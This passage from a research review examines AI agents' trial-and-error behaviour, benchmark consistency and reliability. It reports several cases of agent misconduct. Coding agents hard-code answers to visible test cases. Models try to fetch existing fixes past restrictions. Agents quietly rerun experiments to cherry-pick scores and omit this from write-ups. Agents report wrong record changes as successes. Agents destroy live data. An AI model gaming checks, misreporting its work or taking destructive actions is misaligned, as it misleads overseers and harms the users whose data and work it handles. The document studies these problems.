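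An agent that understood the physics would have ruled out these attempts, or at least the second and third. But the researchers identified the failures by reading the agents' notes and watching videos, with one run per setting. They classed attempts that were bound to fail as poor planning, and persistence with the obvious approach mainly as poor exploration. Limited memory may also have contributed, since the agent saw only its last five steps and its own summaries.

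Inaccurate predictions are only part of the problem. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models test actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. Across four kinds of task, including robot manipulation and a box-pushing puzzle, six models did worse on average with the copy, one did the same and two improved slightly. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every kind of task.

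Part of the harm may come from the published test procedure, in which a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does. But the agents also often failed to decide what to simulate or to act on the result, much as Gemma 2 27B failed to act on its own calculations. GPT-5.5 did benefit from running code in ARC-AGI-3, where it could write a program that predicted the moves and searched through them.

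### Forgetting what earlier steps revealed

An agent can forget when the harness shortens its record or discards its private reasoning. If only the reasoning is missing, the record still shows that the agent opened a file, but not why it decided the fault was elsewhere. The agent has to work this out again, and may reopen the file to do so.

The simplest test is to run the same model with and without its earlier reasoning, as MiniMax (2025) did with its own model, M2. Keeping the reasoning raised M2's score from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp's web-research questions and from 64 to 87 on Tau², a test of conversations that involve tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4. MiniMax gives no step counts, so these figures show that removing earlier reasoning lowers success but not that it adds actions. M2 also works best when it sees its earlier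 reasoning, so other models might lose less without it.

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on it in the harness that preserved the model's reasoning, but that harness also shortened long records differently.

However, agents don't need all their old reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 coding, office, security and web tasks. After each step, a second model scored how predictable each paragraph of reasoning was, and the harness deleted the most predictable 80%. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent wrote 14.4% less text.

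What seems to matter is whether a conclusion exists anywhere else. When a conclusion existed only in the agent's reasoning, the agent later reworked, replanned or reasoned further in 67.3% of cases. When it had already put the conclusion into code, a file or a tool's output, this happened in 36.2%. These figures are only a correlation, so Wang, Luo and colleagues also stopped the agent at fixed points and changed only what it could see:

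- Keeping just the latest reasoning preserved the score, while deleting it lowered the score.
- Deleting reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk made no difference to the final score.
- Hiding a result that the agent had already received made it take another action to get the same information.

The last result is the most direct evidence that forgetting causes extra actions, though it comes from a constructed case.

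This account may also explain why M2 lost so little in software repair. A half-finished repair is stored in the files, while an agent doing web research may record why it ruled out an answer only in its reasoning. But Kimi-K3 doesn't fit this pattern, because in the deletion experiment described earlier, losing all its reasoning hurt it more on the same software benchmark than on a test with unfamiliar tools.

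Memory doesn't fully explain why agents fall back on trial either. In the 2025 Tower of Hanoi experiments, the models repeated the same moves in loops even though they could see every move they had made.

### Which causes experiments support

Researchers have tested the lost-memory explanation by removing information from agents, which then repeated work or failed more often. They have tested the training-incentive explanation by penalizing calls, and agents then made fewer of them, often with no loss of success. A penalty is therefore an effective remedy, but it is still conjecture that the lack of one created the habit in today's leading models, because the experiments used small open models and did not retrace how the leading models acquired it.

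The knowing-doing gap was found in experiments on Gemma 2, and extending it to the leading models of late 2026 is conjecture. The order in which failures occur and Park and colleagues' list of visited cells both support the idea that agents lose track of state. But the list also gave the agent less to remember, so it can't separate poor state tracking from limited memory. The evidence that agents repeat attempts because they misunderstand the physics comes mainly from reading logs, and the experiment with exact simulators suggests that better predictions alone would not stop the repetition.

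## When is trying many actions the better method?

Trying many actions works better than planning when each attempt takes little effort and does no lasting harm, and when a reliable check shows which attempts worked. Proving a theorem that a computer can check meets these conditions, and repairing software that has a good test suite often does. In such cases, an agent may do better by trying sixty ideas than by spending the same effort choosing one.

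### Why repeated attempts work

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, 95% in 60 and 99% in 90. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

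An agent that can recognise success stops at its first successful attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or 20 when p is 5%. A planner that uses ten times as much compute per attempt must therefore succeed more than half the time to solve tasks with less compute on average.

In 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried repeated attempts on real software faults with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. One attempt solved 15.9% of the faults. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one patch passed the tests for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. This result still fell well short of the formula. If each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically every fault.

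### Attempts that fail together

Repeated attempts solve fewer tasks than you would expect from the average success rate, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt on every task would solve about 95% of them within 60 attempts. If it instead has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 60 attempts solve only about 50% of the tasks.

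The household experiment by Oota and colleagues had the same problem. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 60.0% of the tasks in at least one of three runs. Three independent runs with the same success rate per run would have solved 82%. An agent that relies on trial and error therefore needs to change whatever made its earlier attempts fail.

### A check that accepts wrong answers

The formula also assumes that the agent can tell a success from a failure. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also accepts each wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

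p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, 84% of accepted answers are correct. That share drops to 51% if the check accepts 5% of wrong answers. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of attempts are correct, it is 9% even if the check accepts just 1% of wrong answers. More attempts make the agent more likely to find an answer the check accepts, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. A weak check therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, where trial needs the most attempts.

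An agent that sees a check's results can also fit its work to them. In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. For each of ten building tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit versions repeatedly and see how they did on the examples. The researchers then froze the resulting agent and tested it on six unseen cases.

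Eleven of the 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but these eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them had written the answers to its two examples into the code.

Overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop, because the unseen cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. An agent that ignored those parts would fail even without tuning to the examples. The five improvement tasks give a cleaner comparison, since their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, the coding agents' final versions gained 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. The test procedure kept whichever version had scored highest on the visible cases, which favours versions that scored well by chance as well as good ones. But some of the gap clearly came from tuning to the visible cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro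 wrote an agent that matched keywords in a task to instructions for the visible categories, and that agent gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on unseen ones.

In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agents for translating scientific PDFs scored 0 on unseen cases when the builder had no examples, 34.3 when it had two, and 33.2 when it had four. The builder needed feedback from the examples to produce a working agent, even though that feedback covered too little of the requirement.

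Checks can also reject correct work. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for software tests that enforce details the task never mentions. The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set. When the researchers relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches passed. An agent that retries until it passes such a test may discard a correct repair in favor of a later one that happens to match the unstated detail.

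### Attempts that cost something

The chance of causing harm at least once rises with the number of attempts, by the same formula as the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of deleting something important, 60 attempts have a 45% chance of doing so. An agent can often avoid this risk by making its attempts in a copy or a simulation, provided it behaves like the original.

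### How guided search uses trial

Most successful systems that work by trying many actions also use some judgement about which ones to try. They differ in how much they rely on the model for that judgement.

In the repeated-sampling experiment by Brown and colleagues, the model wrote each patch without seeing the others, and the researchers selected patches only by running tests. For mathematics questions without an automatic check, they had to choose answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples, although further samples still included correct answers to questions that all the earlier samples had got wrong.

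Tree search relies on the model's scores for unfinished work. Koh, McAleer and colleagues applied it to web agents in 2024. Their agent, running GPT-4o, proposed several next actions, carried them out on simulated websites and scored each resulting page by how close it seemed to the goal. The harness continued from the best-scoring page, even if that meant going back. Success on a set of visual web tasks rose from about 19% to 26.4%. A bad score could lead the search away from the right branch, and there was no test along the way to correct it. Going back also required resetting the website and replaying earlier actions, which an agent can't do after a real purchase.

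Evolutionary program search uses a language model's judgement to propose programs and a measurement to select among them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It shows Gemini models some of the better programs and asks for changes, then runs the new versions and stores the ones that do well. Each round builds on the progress of earlier rounds, much like the agent that kept every sequence of moves that opened a door. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method.

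Later systems changed what evolves and how. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) discards proposals that are too similar to existing programs, which makes attempts less likely to fail together. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes several related systems. GEPA evolves prompts after reflecting on earlier runs, and GEAR mutates and combines whole states of a research project. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding agent and tests each new version.

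### What extra reasoning effort buys

An operator with a fixed budget can pay for more attempts or for more reasoning in each one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested the second option by running eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at different reasoning-effort settings on the same tasks, with the same prompts and harness.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh, the next level up. At xhigh it solved five tasks it had failed at high, and failed eight it had solved. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, and in a smaller experiment with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The extra thought therefore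 probably didn't make the model worse at those eight tasks. It probably solves them only some of the time, and another attempt helps most on tasks like these.

On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, raising the effort from low to xhigh increased its average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and its model calls per task from 14.7 to 28.4. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On the tasks it solved at every setting, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning. Without private reasoning, it apparently worked through the problems by taking more steps.

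The researchers then tried a simple policy of starting at the lowest effort and repeating the task at the highest only if a correctness check failed. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench for three of the models, including the cost of both attempts.

| Model | Highest effort only | Lowest, then highest after a failure | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
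| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The improvement in success is expected, because the second attempt is the same high-effort attempt the agent would have made anyway, and with a reliable check, a low-effort first attempt can only add successes. A fairer comparison would be with two attempts at the highest effort, which might solve still more tasks but would cost more.

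The saving is less certain. Let the cheap attempt cost c and succeed with probability q, and let the expensive one cost C. The policy costs c + (1 − q)C on average, which is less than C when

q > c/C.

If the cheap attempt costs a quarter as much as the expensive one, trying it first saves money once it solves more than 25% of tasks. The actual threshold is somewhat higher, because the tasks it fails to solve tend to be hard and cost more than average on the second attempt. On Terminal-Bench, trying the cheap attempt first lowered costs for four of the eight models and raised them for the other four.

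It also depends entirely on the check, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked models to choose an effort level from the task description alone, with no check, the models did not consistently do better than random choice.

### Effort spent on finding the answer

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up the solution. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment includes each project's history, which can contain the change that fixed the bug. GPT-5.6 Sol read that change on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh effort.

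Sun, Kwon and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions stopped it. Its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models did worse at their highest effort setting without the history.

Looking for an existing fix is a sensible way to repair software if a fix exists and the user allows the search, much like the mail robot's detour to read the building directory. But it makes the benchmark a poor predictor of how well an agent would repair faults that nobody has fixed, where extra effort would have to go into working out the repair.

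Higher effort also led to more self-checking, in both failed and successful runs. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, it checked its work more often but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a change it was supposed to preserve.

### Research as the hard case

Every condition that makes trying many actions effective is harder to meet in machine-learning research. An attempt may take hours of computation, results vary by chance, and a higher score doesn't prove that the idea behind it is good.

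In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

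On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from older techniques the model had already learned. Owen's full report gives a figure of 2% for Claude Fable 5, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement in their summary.

Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores vary randomly around the baseline in a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the baseline on average. The repeated-attempts formula still applies when the check is noisy, but more attempts then make a lucky score nearly certain. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its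 own.

The test compared the agents with a single human method, SDPO, that had worked well enough to publish. Most ideas that human researchers try would also fall short of it, so the result doesn't show how the agents compare with a typical researcher given the same resources. Knowing the method was not enough to match it, because carrying out an idea was difficult in itself. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the method but still did not match it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor experiments.

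Agents do better when every experiment returns a clear number. In one such task, set by the company Prime Intellect, agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set standard. They started from 3,290 steps, when the latest record claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 set a record for training an image classifier quickly, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), though the title also says it gamed the rules. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) likewise distinguishes tasks with easily verified success from research in general. That distinction may be changing, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR reported fast progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026, after Epoch AI's test.

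### Planning how to spend the attempts

When each attempt takes a lot of resources, planning the trials can be worthwhile. PrimeScientist, a system Yu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, keeps a tree of written research plans. One agent proposes plans and revises them after seeing results, and another carries out the plan that the system selects. Both agents share one token budget, so more planning leaves fewer tokens for experiments.

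The system chooses among branches it has already tested at random, but weights each one by

Q^α, with α = min(1/r, 10),

where Q is the average result from that branch and r is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose two branches have average results of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, α is 1 and the better branch has a 67% chance of selection. With half left, α is 2 and the chance is 80%. With a fifth left, α is 5 and it is 97%. The system explores while it can still use what it learns, then concentrates on what has worked.

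Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's simpler loop in which an agent edits a program, runs it and keeps the change if the score improves. Both used GPT-5, a 2025 model, with 1.5 million tokens per task. On 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist's average score was 10.3% higher (0.774 against 0.702). It also made 50.6% fewer attempts (13.3 against 27.0).

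The evidence that PrimeScientist makes fewer attempts than AutoResearch is stronger than the evidence that it scores higher. Without the single task that improved most, the averages were 0.753 and 0.727, based on one search per task. In three repeated searches on six programming tasks with GPT-5-mini, both systems scored about 0.436, while PrimeScientist averaged 21.6 attempts and AutoResearch 28.4. Since both systems had the same token budget, fewer attempts mainly save money when experiments need a lot of computation outside the model.

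Random choice also performed well. When the researchers kept the tree of plans but picked branches at random, the average over eight tasks was 0.546, compared with 0.598 for the full method and 0.551 for UCT, a standard tree-search rule. Most of the benefit may come from having several sensible plans to choose from.

### Are AI's mathematical results brute force?

Mathematics seems ideal for trying many actions, because a failed proof wastes only computation and a proof checker is a nearly perfect verifier. Some people have therefore suspected that AI's mathematical results in 2026 came simply from making many attempts.

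The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a good test case. The conjecture said that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Claude Fable helped find a three-dimensional map that disproves it. Anyone can check the result by calculating that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map sends three different points to the same point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed it with a proof checker.

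The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map's polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero (Tao's post gives 1,299), but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients between them. Even if each of those 360 could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

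This rules out blind enumeration but not guided search. Mathematicians later explained the example through the multiplication of simple polynomials, and a search limited to maps with that kind of structure would be far smaller. The published map doesn't show how the model found it.

AI's strength in mathematics does not seem to lie mainly in trying many candidates. If it did, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of AI results, since one successful candidate settles the question. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted results on the 300 most-discussed open problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The proofs also draw on existing ideas in ways random trial would not. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a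 technique from Sauer's own work in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems in distant fields.

Trial and error may still matter in choosing problems. A system with a 5% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems would solve about 50, and observers who saw only those 50 would overestimate its ability. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes an earlier remark by Tao that describes AI systems working through long lists of problems and "knocking off the easiest". That description no longer fits well, because djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been solved in six months. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens to solve ten problems cost roughly $2,000. That would pay for only a modest search even if the figure applied to each problem, but it excludes any spending on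 problems the model failed to solve.

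## What does this mean for reliability and predictability?

Frontier agents of 2026 often succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, and their success rate does not show how much harm the failures do. For an agent that handles refunds, four properties matter separately:

- It succeeds once if at least one of several runs produces the right refund.
- It succeeds every time if all the runs do.
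- It fails harmlessly if a bad run ends with, say, a message to a member of staff instead of money sent to the wrong customer.
- It behaves as an observer would expect if a manager who has read its plan can tell which records it will change.

An agent that keeps issuing refunds until one passes a check could eventually succeed on nearly every request and still leave many wrong refunds from its earlier attempts.

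### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it succeeds on all k runs with probability pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of succeeding at least once in five runs, but a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of succeeding on all five. One success is enough for an operator who can check the results and discard failed runs, but a shop whose agent gets one chance with each of five similar customers needs all five runs to succeed.

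Raising an agent's average benchmark score to the power k underestimates how often it succeeds on all k runs of a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest succeeds on all five runs for 70% of the tasks, but raising its 70% average to the fifth power gives about 17%.

Several benchmarks now run each task more than once. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A run failed if the final records contained any wrong, missing or extra change. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per task. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that tests the use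 of desktop programs.

| Tasks and model | Runs per task | Success per run | Success on every run | pᵏ, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87.2% | 84.0% | 50.4% |
| Financial audit, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5.1% |
| Financial audit, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 44% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Financial audit, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Business, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
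| Business, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Business, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.01% |

Agents succeed in all k runs of a task far more often than pᵏ predicts, so many of their failures are on tasks they nearly always fail. On the desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two, and in none on six. An operator could soon learn which of these tasks to give it. This would be much harder with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 89.4% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 10.9% in all 20.

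Consistency depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra was very consistent on desktop tasks but less consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol on financial audits. The two models had the same success rate per run on the audits, but Astra solved 76% of them at least once in eight runs and Sol solved 64%, so Astra succeeded less often on the audits it could solve.

On the 250 security repairs in *CWE-bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5. Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and some but not all on another 44, while Opus passed all four on 132 and some on 66. Their success rates per attempt were within three percentage points of each other, but Opus gains more from retries, so it is the better choice for an operator who can reliably check whether a repair works.

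Agents repeat their successes less consistently on harder tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of operations research, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times. Of 32 easy tasks, the model solved 18 at least once and 7 every time. Of 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven frontier models five times each on 100 software tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for current models, so this figure is not typical of everyday software work.

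Repeating a task word for word is also an easier test of consistency than real use, where people phrase the same request differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures the effect of rewording, though with short questions instead of agent tasks. At its highest effort settings, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 91.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, but only 73.7% correctly every time across close variants of the question. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 97.5% and 92.4%.

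### How much identical runs differ

Small differences early in a run can send an agent down a different path. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text. Benchmark scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers used. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word.

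Scores on a single task can vary much more. In an expense reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Doubao, a ByteDance model, was consistent but performed poorly, scoring 0.10 in all three runs.

When agents repeat a task, their overall steps tend to vary less than the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each and scored consistency from 0 to 1. The sequence of tools averaged 0.87, while the details of each call, such as search queries and date formats, averaged 0.69.

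GPT-6 Astra's path varied little between runs of the same desktop task. For a typical task, the longest and shortest runs differed by only one batch of actions. But in one spreadsheet task, cleaning up film titles, its five successful runs took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches. In the longest run, it entered separate formulas for successive rows, which took 97 seconds in all. In the shortest, it selected the whole column and filled it with one formula in 40 seconds, and the finished spreadsheet looked the same.

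In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how the quality of agents' work varies. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored the result by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715. They tested three harnesses with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times.

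Scores from runs of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. Comparing two combinations on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Someone who tries two agents a few times and keeps the better one may therefore be choosing by luck. Repeated attempts still helped produce a better program, as the best of three attempts that followed the rules typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt.

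Cost can depend more on the harness than on the model. At list prices, the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 per run in one harness and $1.86 in another, mostly because the cheaper one could reuse more text that the model had already processed.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The repeated-attempts formula also gives the risk of lasting damage from trial and error. If each untested action has a 0.1% chance of causing such damage, the risk is about 5% over 50 actions and about 39% over 500.

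This calculation assumes that every action is equally risky, that the risks are independent, and that the agent does not learn to be more careful as it works. In practice, reading a file is nearly always safe, while deleting one may not be. If only 10 of the 500 actions can do lasting damage, the total risk is about 1%.

Damaging actions may also come in groups, because one wrong belief can cause many in a row. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being damaging, a run of 500 actions will have 0.5 damaging actions on average. If they always came in groups of ten, only about 5% of runs would have any, but each of those runs would have ten.

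Planning lowers the risk by reducing the number of steps, n. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning effort from low to medium cut its average on desktop tasks from 56 steps to 32.5 and raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. If each step carried a 0.1% risk, taking 32.5 steps instead of 56 would lower the total risk from 5.4% to 3.2%.

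Checking each action before it runs lowers q, the chance that a single action does damage. A check that catches nine out of ten damaging actions would reduce the risk over 500 actions from 39% to about 5%. Without the check, the risk would be about 1% if the agent made 490 of its 500 attempts in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and only 10 on the real one.

A sandbox does not protect real systems if it is connected to them. In September 2026, Anthropic found that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly in some security tests, discounting evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

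### Documented damage

Coding agents have destroyed real data. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. In April, the founder of PocketOS said that a coding agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*).

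TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation about Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a folder entry that leads to another folder, so a command to delete everything in one folder can also delete files in another. Outside software companies, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a finished season.

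The database and junction cases seem to come from a wrong belief about the environment rather than from a long series of attempts. A planning agent with the same belief could write a short, sensible plan and do the same damage in one action. Planning therefore protects data only as far as the agent's world model is correct. A person watching the screen also has little chance to intervene within nine seconds, so the harness or the system itself has to block the command in advance, for example by denying the agent permission to delete live data.

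These reports don't show how common such damage is. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases that involved no attacker, but Cyera sells protection against this risk, and calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that ended safely.

Benchmarks can measure how often agents succeed and follow rules, though only in simulated work. *BizAgentBench* (2026) checks separately whether an agent reached its goal, followed the required process and respected rules that protect records. Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in 2 of 50 runs, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 125 of 150. Every model broke process rules more often than protection rules. GPT-6 Sol attempted each task three times. It met all the requirements in 61.3% of runs, but it met them in all three attempts for only 40.0% of tasks.

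Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible fault. On average across models, 10.3% of failures were wrong changes to records, which the agent sometimes reported as successes. For Claude Opus 5, it was 2.0% of failures, or about 0.7% of all runs. The real share of runs with a wrong change may be higher, because each run received only one label. They classed most failures as tool problems, a category that includes runs where the agent carried on as if a failed action had worked.

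### Whether better models are more reliable

More accurate models have been only slightly more reliable, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each of the 165 tasks in one part of GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench.

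They measure consistency of outcome as the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task it always fails. A task it solves in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one it solves in three scores 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs, chance would raise that agent's average score to about 0.23, so low scores on this measure are somewhat flattering.

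Outcome consistency was low for all the models and improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. Between runs, the agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable planning, but a good plan can have independent steps in either order. Resource use also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on harder tasks.

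Rewording an instruction affected many models more than technical faults did. The agents usually recovered when tools failed or data formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when given the same request in different words.

The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But users can't identify failures from calibration alone. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always says it is 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, even though it is equally confident in its successes and failures. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at reporting higher confidence for successes than for failures. On GAIA, they were not, and some of the newest were worse.

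The study also measures safety. It calculates a risk score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, where a severe violation counts as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation (0.25) on 10% of tasks therefore has the same score, 0.025, as one that commits a severe violation on 2.5%. An operator would usually prefer the agent with the minor violations, so the severity of the worst failures matters as well as the average. The most recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong payments or refunds were the most common violation.

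The study used only one harness per benchmark, and its models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Astra's results on desktop tasks show that a frontier agent can now be very consistent in at least one setting. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that agents remain far from perfect on realistic work and that researchers keep introducing harder tasks. The results on financial audits and business tasks support their argument.

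### Whether longer tasks produce less coherent errors

An agent can fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average result, and variance, which is the spread of its results around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

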